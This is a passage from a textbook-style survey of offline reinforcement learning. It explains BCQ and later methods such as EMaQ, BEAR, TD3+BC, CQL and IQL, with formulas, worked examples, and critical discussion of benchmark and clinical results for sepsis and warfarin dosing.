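*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes the important idea in BCQ as maximising over plausible actions like those in the dataset, rather than the architecture. Later work supports this view, since methods still sample candidate actions and choose the best, but have dropped the perturbation network and, for the most part, the VAE.

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the perturbation network. They reasoned that a good enough model of the data and enough samples would make it unnecessary. Their target is

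y = r + γ max_i Q'(s', a_i), where a_1, …, a_N come from G(s')

and Q' is the lowest of eight target Q-networks. The agent follows the same rule when it acts. Only N now controls how far it departs from the data.

For finite problems they proved that N = 1 gives the value of the behaviour policy, that a larger N never gives a lower value, and that the value approaches that of the best policy within the behaviour policy's support as N grows. Their theory also measures the cost of stopping at a finite N. Let Δ(s, N) be the difference between the value of the best supported action in s and the average value of the best of N samples. The loss in value is then at most

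γ/(1 − γ) × max_s Δ(s, N)

With γ = 0.99, an average loss of 0.1 per decision could add up to 9.9 over the long run. Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed measuring the difficulty of an offline problem by how quickly Δ falls as N grows. If good actions are common in the data, a few samples are enough.

In practice, N could be surprisingly small. In tests of values from 5 to 400 on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning, N = 5 already brought large improvements in most of the walking and running tasks. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, choosing the best of five random actions in each state increased the return from 0 to about 2,000.

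More samples did not always help, contrary to the theorem, which assumes exact values. On datasets that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, scores tended to fall as N increased. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggested that errors in the value estimates might be responsible, but their training curves point to more than one cause. On the walker, performance rose to a high level and then collapsed. On HalfCheetah, scores for large N were still improving when training stopped, and on Hopper, a larger batch size mostly solved the problem.

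They also replaced the VAE with an autoregressive model, which generates an action one component at a time, with each component depending on the earlier ones. For each component, the model picks one of 40 equal intervals covering the component's range, then draws a random number within it. Unlike the VAE in BCQ, this model is fully trained before the Q-networks start training.

With a VAE in place of the autoregressive model, the same algorithm scored much lower on most tasks and never improved steadily with N. The two models had performed almost identically when they controlled the robot alone, so how well a model clones behavior is a poor guide to how well it generates candidates. The likely reason for the gap is that the vectors a VAE's encoder produces for the recorded actions don't match the normal distribution from which it later draws z. Many draws then decode to actions that represent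 the data badly, and comparing more candidates raises the chance that the Q-networks overrate one of these. Ghasemipour and colleagues did not conclude that autoregressive models are inherently better, and they found theirs slow to sample from.

Their comparison with BCQ gave both algorithms the same kind of autoregressive model, so it mainly tests whether the perturbation network is useful. These are some of the scores, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

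| Task | Behaviour cloning | BCQ | EMaQ | Best N for EMaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, complete demonstrations | 27.2 | 26.5 | 36.9 | 64 |
| Kitchen robot, partial demonstrations | 46.2 | 69.3 | 74.6 | 8 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 59.0 | 25.5 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 | none worked |
| Robotic hand turning a pen | 24.5 | 43.8 | 27.9 | 128 |

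Removing the perturbation network helped on the kitchen and small-maze tasks but not on the pen task, where small corrections to the generated actions may have mattered more. Every method failed on the larger mazes. Each score comes from the best setting tried for that method. For BCQ in the walking and running tests, the settings included five values of Φ from 0.005 to 0.5. Choosing settings this way requires trying policies in the environment, which an offline user may be unable to do.

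### Choosing the best of N samples

From 2022, diffusion models replaced earlier methods of proposing actions. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible action remains, so it can represent complicated mixtures of behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) trains such a model on the dataset and selects among its samples, and it compares this approach to EMaQ and BCQ.

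Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowRL*, call this selection rule best-of-N sampling and describe it as the simplest way to combine a diffusion policy with learned values. They trace it to papers from 2022 and 2023, which is accurate for diffusion policies, but BCQ used the same rule with a VAE in 2019. They report that researchers increasingly use it when evaluating trained diffusion policies because it improves performance, although it requires more computation at each decision. When used only during evaluation, the rule determines which action the agent takes but does not keep unseen actions out of the training targets. BCQ and EMaQ use it both to choose the agent's actions and to compute the training targets.

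Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, learn a velocity field that carries random noise to an action. *Value Flows* (2025) trains one by behaviour cloning, samples N actions from it and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The paper describes this as an implicit KL constraint on the policy. If no two candidates tie, the divergence from the cloned policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 3.6 for N = 100. This divergence doesn't depend on the value estimates, so inflated values cannot loosen the constraint. For further training with new data, *Value Flows* switches to a separate policy, trained to choose actions with high estimated values while staying close to the cloned policy.

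*Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) still uses a VAE, but trains it on contrasting examples so that it learns what to avoid as well as what to generate. The examples to avoid are directions at right angles to the recorded action. For a robot with two joints and a recorded action of (0.6, 0.8), one such direction is (−0.8, 0.6). The method is meant for learning from replay buffers in general, and on simulated robots it was competitive with both offline and ordinary off-policy algorithms. Its theory assumes that the recorded actions in each state lie close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface and that the encoder roughly preserves angles and distances. If the data contain several distinct ways of doing the task, a direction at right angles to one recorded action could still be a sensible choice.

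In robotics, the proposals can now come from a large pretrained model. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VGAS*, started with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. After fine-tuning on only five demonstrations per task, the model usually moved towards the right object but often missed the grasp by a little. Their method samples N short sequences of actions from the model, and a learned Q-function picks one. For sequences of h steps, the target is

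y = R_h + γ^h max_i Q'(s_{t+h}, A_i)

where R_h is the discounted reward collected during the recorded sequence and the A_i are N sequences that the frozen model proposes for the state reached afterwards. This is EMaQ's target with whole sequences in place of single actions. It can work only if the fine-tuned model proposes something close to a good movement often enough, which the paper states as an explicit assumption.

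Xu and colleagues combined sampling with two added losses to control overestimation. With so few demonstrations, the Q-function could still give a high value to a proposal that misses the object. One loss ties the values of such proposals to the scale of the training targets, and the other ranks proposals by their distance from the demonstrated movement. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the full method achieved consistently higher success rates than fine-tuning alone or standard offline reinforcement learning.

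## The version for discrete actions and its test on Atari games

Continuous BCQ samples candidate actions because it can't list every force a robot's joints could apply. An Atari controller has at most 18 actions, so a model of the data can assign each one a probability. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) used this in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* to build a much simpler version of BCQ without an autoencoder or perturbation network.

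### A threshold on relative probability

The generative model G is now a classifier, trained to predict the recorded action from the state. Its output G(a | s) estimates how likely the behaviour policy is to take action a in state s. The agent may take an action only if that probability, divided by the probability of the likeliest action, exceeds a threshold τ. The allowed actions in state s are therefore

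A(s) = {a : G(a | s) / max_b G(b | s) > τ}

and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. The same restriction applies in the training target:

y = r + γ max_{a' ∈ A(s')} Q'(s', a')

where Q' is the frozen target network. The published algorithm uses the Double DQN form of this target:

y = r + γ Q'(s', a*), where a* = argmax_{a' ∈ A(s')} Q(s', a')

Suppose the classifier and the current Q-network give these numbers for a state with four actions:

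| Action | Probability | Divided by the largest | Q-value | Allowed at τ = 0.3 | Allowed at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 7 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 20 | no | no |

DQN picks action 4. BCQ picks action 2 with the threshold τ at 0.3 and action 3 with τ at 0.2. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the frozen network values action 2 at 4.6 and action 4 at 18. The Double DQN target at τ = 0.3 is then 1 + 0.99 × 4.6, or about 5.6. Without the threshold, the target would use action 4 and be about 18.8.

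Dividing by the largest probability ensures that at least one action always passes. If 18 actions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.06, and a cut-off of 0.3 on the undivided probabilities would exclude them all. At τ = 0 the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. As τ approaches 1, only the most likely action remains, so the agent imitates the data.

The threshold measures how common an action is relative to the alternatives, not how much data the log holds on it. If the state in the table came up 1,000 times, the log would contain about 60 trials of action 4. That is probably enough for a decent estimate, but BCQ would still exclude the action. If the state came up ten times, BCQ would allow action 2 based on about three trials. SPIBB's threshold counts trials, so it would treat these cases the other way round.

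### Nine games and one behaviour policy

For each of nine Atari games, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a DQN agent online for 10 million steps, then stopped its training and had it collect a new dataset of 10 million transitions. In 80% of episodes the agent acted at random on a fifth of its steps (ε = 0.2), and in the rest it hardly ever did (ε = 0.001). The dataset therefore included the agent's best play and some exploration. They chose a single fixed policy because real systems generally run one policy for some time before updating it, whereas earlier successes on Atari had used the whole training history of a changing agent.

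The Atari test compared discrete BCQ, with τ = 0.3, to four other methods. DQN was the plain baseline. QR-DQN predicts the distribution of returns, using 50 quantiles, and REM trains random mixtures of 200 value estimates. KL-Control, developed by Jaques and others for dialogue, penalises departures from an estimate of the behaviour policy. It had previously outperformed a cruder discrete version of BCQ. Each method trained on the fixed data for 10 million steps, with three random seeds, and played ten test episodes every 50,000 steps.

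BCQ outperformed the other four methods in all nine games, but in most it only matched the online DQN playing without exploration noise. DQN, QR-DQN and REM did poorly, and even QR-DQN, the best of the three, generally scored below the noisy policy that had collected the data. KL-Control often started well and then failed. These comparisons come from learning curves, since the paper has no table of scores.

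The methods with the best returns also had stable value estimates, and falls in performance coincided with diverging values. KL-Control's values diverged downwards, except in Enduro and Seaquest, where it played well. Its target uses the lowest of five estimates, which may have let downward errors accumulate. Fujimoto and colleagues blamed extrapolation error for the failure of the standard algorithms. The curves are consistent with that explanation, but they show only that poor performance and diverging values occurred together. In the later tandem experiments, a passive DQN often played badly without strongly overestimating values.

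### Why BCQ came close to imitation

Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that, because the data contained so little exploration, BCQ achieved "something closer to robust imitation" than true offline reinforcement learning.

If both kinds of episode are about equally long, the average ε is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 0.16. In a game with four actions, a random step picks each action a quarter of the time, so each action that the DQN agent does not prefer has a probability of about 0.04, and the preferred action has about 0.88. The ratio of the first to the second is about 0.046, far below the threshold of 0.3. With 18 actions it is about 0.01. An exact classifier would therefore leave BCQ only the DQN agent's preferred action in every state, and the Q-values would not affect its play. BCQ would play exactly like the noise-free DQN, which is roughly what happened in most of the games.

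A second action would pass only if the threshold were very low or the behaviour policy chose actions at random very often. With four actions and τ = 0.3, ε would have to be above 0.63.

This is an inference, and a real classifier is not exact. The researchers added a small penalty that discourages extreme outputs, but by the same reasoning it would raise the four-action ratio only to about 0.06. Errors in predicting the preferred action matter more. If the DQN agent goes left in some frames and right in nearly identical ones, the classifier may give both moves a substantial probability, and BCQ then chooses between them by their Q-values. BCQ could improve on the DQN agent in such states.

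We can't tell from the benchmark how often that happened, because it did not include behaviour cloning. A cloned classifier that always took its most likely action would also have removed the exploration noise. Without that comparison, the results show that the constraint prevented a collapse, but not that learning values added anything to imitation.

### Estimating the value of a treatment policy

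Since 2019, researchers have often applied discrete BCQ to medical records, where doses fall naturally into a few categories. Clinicians also vary more in their choices than a nearly greedy Atari agent, so more than one action is more likely to pass the threshold. But researchers can't test the learned policy by running it in a game, so it is hard to tell whether it is good.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trained discrete BCQ to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using 18,377 intensive-care stays from the hospital database MIMIC-III. The 25 actions combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, so an estimated value of 95 means an estimated survival rate of 95%. The clinicians' treatment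 scored 94.09.

To score a policy, they used weighted importance sampling. Few patients' recorded treatment closely matches a policy's choices, so few carry much weight. A stay of 80 hours contains 20 four-hour decisions, and if a clinician agreed with the policy on 80% of them independently, the chance of agreement on all 20 would be about 1%. The effective sample size measures how much usable data remains:

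ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where w_i is the weight of patient i. For 100 equally weighted patients it is 100. If one of them has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, it falls to 3.9.

Sun and Tang varied the length of the time step and estimated the clinicians' behaviour in two ways, with a nearest-neighbour classifier and with a neural network. These are some of the results on a test set of about 2,750 stays:

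| Behaviour model | Policy's time step | Test data's time step | Estimated survival, % (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4 hours | 1 hour | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 |
| Neural network | 8 hours | 2 hours | 96.9 (91.6–99.9) | 2 |
| Neural network | 4 hours | 8 hours | 97.1 (95.4–98.6) | 214 |
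| Neural network | 8 hours | 8 hours | 94.1 (92.4–95.6) | 431 |

The estimate of 96.9 has an effective sample size of about two patients, so it is weak evidence of an improvement on the clinicians. On the validation data, estimates were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it rose. The fourth row is an exception, with a high estimate and a fairly large effective sample size. Of the 32 combinations that Sun and Tang tested, only three have a 95% interval entirely above the clinicians' 94.09, and with so many comparisons, one or two of those could be due to chance. The learned policies also chose treatments in very different proportions from the clinicians, which Sun and Tang acknowledge may limit the policies' clinical usefulness.

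How the data represent a patient can change the score as much as the treatment policy does. In *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025) ran the same BCQ algorithm, with τ = 0.3, on three encodings of similar MIMIC-III records. Survival counted as 1 and death as −1. The scores were just above 0.5, 0.68 and 0.75, and the encoder that best predicted a patient's next measurements led to the worst policy. About 6% of the patients died, so the clinicians' average return would be 0.88 before discounting. The scores alone therefore don't demonstrate an improvement on the clinicians' care. Khakharova and colleagues also note that importance sampling needs the clinicians' action probabilities, which the records don't contain. A second model has to estimate them, and its errors bias the score.

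### Keeping closer to the clinicians

A policy is easier to evaluate when it departs from normal practice less often. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the daily decision of whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, over at most eight days. They grouped patients into 60 states and used a tabular planning method with BCQ's constraint and a pessimistic penalty for uncertainty. In states where the choice seemed to make little difference, the policy left the decision to the clinicians.

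It deferred in 36 states, recommended the clinicians' majority choice in 22 and went against it in two. On 6,805 hospital stays from a later year, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% interval for the reduction was about zero to 1.1 percentage points. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the test set.

Without the rule for deferring to clinicians, none of the policies reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation set, so the researchers could not evaluate any of them reliably. BCQ's constraint was still in place in those runs, so excluding unlikely actions may be enough to stabilise learning but still leave a policy that differs too much from the recorded decisions to evaluate reliably.

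Lee and colleagues also list unmeasured confounding as a limitation. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look unwell in ways the record omits, the drug will appear harmful. A threshold on action probabilities does not prevent this, because the misleading action may be very common.

### Outcomes that the records do not contain

A simulator built from medical records avoids importance sampling, but its designers must decide what happens after treatments that clinicians rarely gave. In ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark based on MIMIC-III, only 2,238 of 17,825 combinations of patient state and treatment have more than 20 records. By default, a rarer treatment has the average effect of the well-recorded treatments in the same state. Under an alternative setting, the patient dies.

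Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, calculated how far such assumptions affect the estimated survival rate. They used a tabular version of discrete BCQ, both as trained and with an added restriction to well-recorded treatments:

| Policy | Rare treatments always fatal | Rare treatments average | Rare treatments always successful |
|---|---|---|---|
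| BCQ, well-recorded treatments only | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ without that restriction | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Under the default setting, BCQ appears to save two more patients per hundred than the clinicians do. But the clinicians gave at least one rare treatment in 48% of stays, and if they had good reasons for those choices, their true survival rate could be higher than BCQ's. We cannot conclude from the data that any of the 19 policies compared beats the clinicians, or even random treatment, unless we assume that rare treatments are no better than the usual ones. BCQ without the extra restriction used a rare treatment in 13% of stays, so its own threshold did not limit it to treatments with plenty of evidence.

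These ranges cover only the invented outcomes. Alif and colleagues repeated the exercise on a sepsis simulator with known dynamics. When they estimated the effects of the well-recorded treatments from data, as anyone building a real benchmark must, about one in ten of the rankings that had seemed secure was wrong.

### Warfarin dosing

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, gives researchers more to learn from than sepsis does. A regular blood test, the INR, shows whether the dose is right, so the learner can receive a reward for each day in the target range instead of a single reward at the end. The difficulty is that patients visit the clinic at irregular intervals. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, adapted BCQ to this by changing the target to

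y = ρ + γ^k max_{a' ∈ A(s')} Q'(s', a')

where k is the number of days until the next visit and ρ is the discounted reward collected in between. With γ = 0.99, the value of the next state counts for 0.93 after a week and 0.74 after 30 days.

Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, trained this version on 22,502 patients from three clinical trials and tested it on 5,730 from a fourth. Because they considered importance sampling prone to over-optimistic results, they instead compared clinics by how closely doctors' doses agreed with BCQ's recommendations. Each 10% increase in agreement was associated with 6.8 percentage points more time in the target range and an 11% lower rate of stroke, other clots blocking an artery, or major bleeding.

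A simple published rule that changes the dose by fixed percentages depending on the latest INR did almost as well, with figures of 6.1 points and 10%. Giving BCQ more information about the patient, such as age and other medicines, did not help.

Better clinics might get better results for reasons unrelated to dosing. To check this, Petch and colleagues looked at patients in the same trial who took a different drug, and found no significant association between their outcomes and their clinic's agreement with BCQ. Good INR control could still be partly a cause of agreement as well as a result of it, because the doctor and the algorithm will usually both leave the dose alone when a patient's INR is in range.

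Some studies judge the algorithm by how closely it matches a reference dose. The review *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* describes a study by Ji and others in which BCQ came within 20% of the target dose 98.55% of the time, compared with 64.07% for a standard prediction method. The study set the threshold τ to 0.8, which allows only actions more than 80% as likely as the most common one. At that setting BCQ is close to behaviour cloning, and a high score for matching doses is weak evidence that patients would do better.

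## Other ways to handle unseen actions

BCQ uses a model of the dataset's actions to decide which actions the agent may consider. Its successors instead handle unseen actions in the actor's update, the loss that trains the Q-function, or the target. The strictest one excludes unseen actions from value training, several include them but lower their estimated values, and others only keep the policy close to the dataset's actions.

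### Matching support instead of density

Kumar and colleagues considered BCQ's constraint too strict and proposed bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR) in 2019. An agent that draws its candidate actions from a model of the data tends to take each action about as often as the behaviour policy does, reproducing that policy's density. BEAR aims to constrain only the support, the set of actions the behaviour policy takes at all.

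Copying the density performs badly when the behaviour policy is poor. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses at random among 100 actions, one of which gives a reward of 10 and the others 0. An exact copy averages 0.1. BCQ with ten candidates and no perturbation has the good action among them about 10% of the time, so it averages just under 1. A policy that only has to stay within the support can take the good action every time and average 10. If the data come from an expert who takes the good action 90% of the time, a copy already averages 9, so the freedom to change the proportions adds only 1.

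That freedom has a price, because a larger set of allowed policies can stray further from the data. Kumar and colleagues proved that the learned policy's value falls short of the best possible one by at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [C(Π) δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) α(Π)]

where Π is the set of allowed policies and δ is the expected error in fitting the targets. C(Π) measures how far the allowed policies can take the agent from the data, and α(Π) measures the loss from excluding better policies. Enlarging the set raises C(Π) and lowers α(Π). Their proposed compromise is to allow every policy that avoids actions with a probability below ε under the behaviour policy.

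Their bound on C(Π) for this set grows as the rarest reachable state becomes less frequent in the data. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and a rarest state that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, C(Π) could be about 940,000 times as large as for the behaviour policy alone. Liu and colleagues exposed this weakness with their rare states.

Each training step of BEAR goes as follows:

1. Draw several actions for the next state from the target copy of the actor. Score each with BCQ's weighting of the lowest and highest Q-values, and put the best score into the target.
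2. Fit the Q-networks to the target.
3. Draw a few actions from the actor and a few from the data, and measure the distance between the two sets.
4. Adjust the actor to increase the lowest of the Q-networks' estimates, while a self-adjusting weight keeps the distance below about 0.05.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = mean k(x, x') − 2 × mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y')

Here x and x' are actions from the actor, y and y' are actions from the data, and k is larger when two actions are more similar. With unlimited samples, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so strictly it compares densities. Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that with few samples it behaves roughly like a comparison with a uniform distribution over the support. In their tests, four samples worked slightly better than ten. BEAR therefore only approximates a support constraint,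 and the approximation relies on a crude estimate of the MMD.

The BEAR paper compared BEAR with BCQ on simulated robots, using five random seeds. On a million transitions from a partially trained policy, BEAR outperformed BCQ by a wide margin, and BCQ's returns often stayed close to those of behaviour cloning. On data from a random policy, BCQ did poorly, while BEAR did well and unconstrained TD3 often did too. On expert data, both BCQ and BEAR did well. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

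BCQ's earlier success with noisy demonstrations is consistent with this, because most actions in those demonstrations were close to an expert's, whereas a half-trained policy may rarely take the best action. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

### Penalising distance from the data

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make an ordinary algorithm work offline with as few changes as possible. Their method, TD3+BC, adds a behaviour cloning term to TD3's actor update. The actor π now maximises

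λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where λ = α / (average of |Q|)

and a is the recorded action. The only other change is to rescale each feature of the state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose a robot has one joint, the recorded action is 0.2, the average Q-value is 100, and the critic's estimate rises by 10 for each unit of action. One update with the default α = 2.5 works like this:

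1. λ is 2.5/100 = 0.025, so the critic pushes the action upwards with a force of 0.025 × 10 = 0.25.
2. The penalty pulls the action back with a force of twice its distance from 0.2.
3. The two forces balance at a distance of 0.125, so the actor moves towards 0.325.

The method divides by the average Q-value so that the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the result. If every reward were ten times as large, the slope and the average Q-value would both grow tenfold. But if an error made the critic's slope four times as steep, the actor would move towards 0.7. A large enough error can overcome this penalty, whereas BCQ's perturbation has a fixed limit Φ.

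The critic's target is the same as in TD3. As *SelfBC* (2024) writes it out, it is

y = r + γ min_{i=1,2} Q'_i(s', π'(s') + noise)

and the action in it comes from the actor, so it may be an unseen one. TD3+BC therefore tolerates unseen actions and relies on the actor to stay close enough to the data for the estimates to be usable.

A squared penalty is also a problem when the data contain several good actions for the same situation. If some drivers steered left around an obstacle and others steered right, the penalty pulls the actor towards the middle, where the obstacle is, and the critic has to counteract that pull.

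Fujimoto and Gu found almost no difference between α = 2 and α = 3 in their walking and running tasks, but performance began to fall on some datasets at α = 1, which favours imitation, and at α = 4, which favours the critic. The best setting can be very different for other tasks. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports better results from a small α for tasks with two robotic hands and uses 0.2, which is much closer to pure cloning.

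The main attraction of TD3+BC was its simplicity. It trained in 39 minutes, while the published code for CQL took over four hours on the same machine. Its scores on 15 datasets totalled 979, compared with 764 for CQL and 595 for behaviour cloning. Its final policies were still unstable, like those of the other offline methods in the comparison. A policy with a good average could do badly in some episodes, and its score could depend on when training stopped.

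Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built an improved version called ReBRAC. It penalises distance from the data in the critic's target as well as in the actor's update:

y = r + γ [Q'(s', a') − β₂ (a' − â')²]

where a' is the actor's next action and â' is the one the log recorded. The actor's penalty has a separate weight, β₁. An unseen action now enters the target at a discount that grows with its distance from the record. ReBRAC also adds layer normalisation, an extra layer in each network, larger training samples for the walking and running tasks, and a discount factor of 0.999 for the mazes.

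The researchers then removed one component at a time. These are average scores over all the tasks, with 100 as expert performance:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| Without the penalty in the target | 71.5 |
| Without the extra layers | 61.9 |
| Without layer normalisation | 38.0 |
| Without the penalty on the actor | 11.4 |
| TD3+BC with a retuned α | 58.3 |

The new penalty contributed very little, and most of the improvement over TD3+BC came from the network and training settings. None of these settings was enough on its own. Adding only layer normalisation to TD3+BC gave a score of 60.2, and adding only larger samples made the score drop to 7.9. The penalty on the actor was still essential, and although layer normalisation may keep values from diverging, it did not replace that penalty in these tests.

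### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) puts no constraint on the actor and changes the values instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-function to minimise the average of

α [ln Σ_{a'} exp Q(s, a') − Q(s, a)] + ½ (Q(s, a) − y)²

over the recorded pairs (s, a). The last term is the usual squared error. In the bracket, the logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions. Minimising it lowers the actions with the highest current values, while the other part of the bracket raises the recorded action.

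At square 3 of the corridor, the network valued the recorded move right at 1 and the unseen move left at 1.3. With α = 1 and a step size of 0.5, CQL corrects this as follows:

1. The exponentials are 2.72 for right and 3.67 for left. As shares of their sum, they are 0.43 and 0.57.
2. The penalty pushes each action down by its share, so left goes down by 0.5 × 0.57, to 1.01.
3. Right also goes down by its share but goes up by 1 for being the recorded action. The net change is 0.5 × 0.57 upwards, to 1.29.
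4. The robot now prefers to go right and reaches the charger.

The value of 1.29 is too high, but the squared error will pull it back towards 1. Nothing in the log pulls the value of going left back up, so it keeps falling. CQL therefore lowers the values of unseen actions without forbidding them. With continuous actions, the algorithm has to approximate the sum by sampling, which makes it slower.

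Recorded actions can end up with values that are too high, as in this example. The guarantee concerns the policy as a whole: if α is large enough, its estimated value is no higher than its true value. Leaving out sampling error, each state lowers the estimate by

α [Σ_a π(a | s)² / β(a | s) − 1]

where β is the behaviour policy. For a learned policy that always takes one action, the bracket is 1/β(a | s) − 1. It is 0.11 if the behaviour policy took that action 90% of the time, and 9 if it took it 10% of the time. These amounts accumulate over later steps, up to a hundredfold when γ = 0.99.

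The penalty thus depends on the density of the data, and a good action that a poor behaviour policy seldom took gets the largest deduction. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the effect on mixtures of random and expert data from two simulated robots, where CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose. When CQL fails, its values are typically safe but too low to identify the best policy.

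CQL nevertheless did much better than BEAR on mixed data. On a mixture of random and expert data from the hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues report that CQL scored 110.5 and BEAR 10.1. On a mixture of mediocre and expert data, BEAR scored 4.0, CQL 111.0 and plain behaviour cloning 111.9.

It is less clear how much of CQL's performance comes from the penalty. Fujimoto and Gu point out that its code also changed the network's size and the actor's learning rate, first trained the actor by imitation, and picked the best of several sampled actions during tests. When they removed these additions, performance dropped sharply on many datasets.

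*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, a later paper, lowers the estimated values of actions outside the range that the robot can physically take. This makes the estimates fall towards the edge of that range without directly penalizing every unseen action inside it.

### Keeping unseen actions out of the target

SARSA's targets contain only recorded actions, but they teach the learner the value of the behaviour policy, which may be poor. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to estimate the value of the best recorded action instead, still without evaluating any unseen one. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) adds a network V(s) for the value of a state and trains it with a lopsided squared error:

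|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action better than V(s) gets a weight of 0.9 and a worse one gets 0.1, so V(s) settles near the top of the recorded actions' values. Statisticians call the result an expectile, which is the ordinary average when τ = 0.5.

In the stitching example, the log contained actions a and b in state M, worth 1 and 10, and an untried action c that the learner's table valued at 50. IQL handles it in three steps:

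1. It fits V(M) to the values of a and b. With τ = 0.9 and one record of each, V(M) is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1.
2. It trains the Q-function towards r + γV(s'). The move from S to M gets a value of 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19, close to the correct 9, and the value of c never enters the calculation.
3. It trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each a weight of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where β is a setting. A β of zero gives ordinary cloning. With β = 3, almost all the weight in M goes to b.

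Keeping V and Q separate is important when outcomes are random. If IQL applied the lopsided error directly to the targets, it would favour lucky outcomes as well as good actions. Instead, the Q-function averages over the recorded outcomes of each action, and IQL uses the lopsided error only to compare actions. IQL will still overrate an action whose only recorded trial was lucky, as BCQL does.

Kostrikov and colleagues proved that V approaches the value of the best action within the behaviour policy's support as τ approaches 1. At the settings they used, 0.7 for walking and running and 0.9 for the mazes, the frequency of the good action still matters:

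| Share of b among the records | V(M) at τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 | 5.5 |

IQL can therefore undervalue a state where the best action is rare. A higher τ reduces the problem but makes training harder, because a few records get most of the weight.

IQL avoids unseen actions during training, but its policy may still choose them in use. The policy network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, which can fall between two good recorded actions. Park and colleagues' results, described earlier, also suggest that IQL's kind of weighted imitation can leave much of the information in the learned values unused.

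On six datasets in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, IQL's scores totalled 378, compared with 304 for CQL and 164 for TD3+BC. Few or none of the recorded runs in the larger mazes lead from start to goal, so the learner has to stitch together parts of different runs. On nine walking and running datasets, IQL and CQL scored about the same, with totals of 692 and 699. IQL trained in 20 minutes, a quarter of the time CQL took in the same framework.

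IQL's value learning is still used with newer kinds of policy. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), a paper on policies that generate an action with a one-step flow model, describes IQL's V as a way to identify the better actions in the dataset and guide the policy towards them. A high expectile is more conservative than a maximum over all actions. The paper describes it as more conservative than an average, but it lies above the average of the recorded actions.

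### Lowering values where networks disagree

Distance from the data is an imperfect guide to error, since a network may predict some unseen actions well. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, base the discount on disagreement instead. Their first method, SAC-N, is soft actor-critic with N Q-networks in place of two:

y = r + γ [min_{j=1,…,N} Q'_j(s', a') − β ln π(a' | s')]

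The action a' comes from the current policy, and the last term, which is part of ordinary SAC, rewards the policy for staying random.

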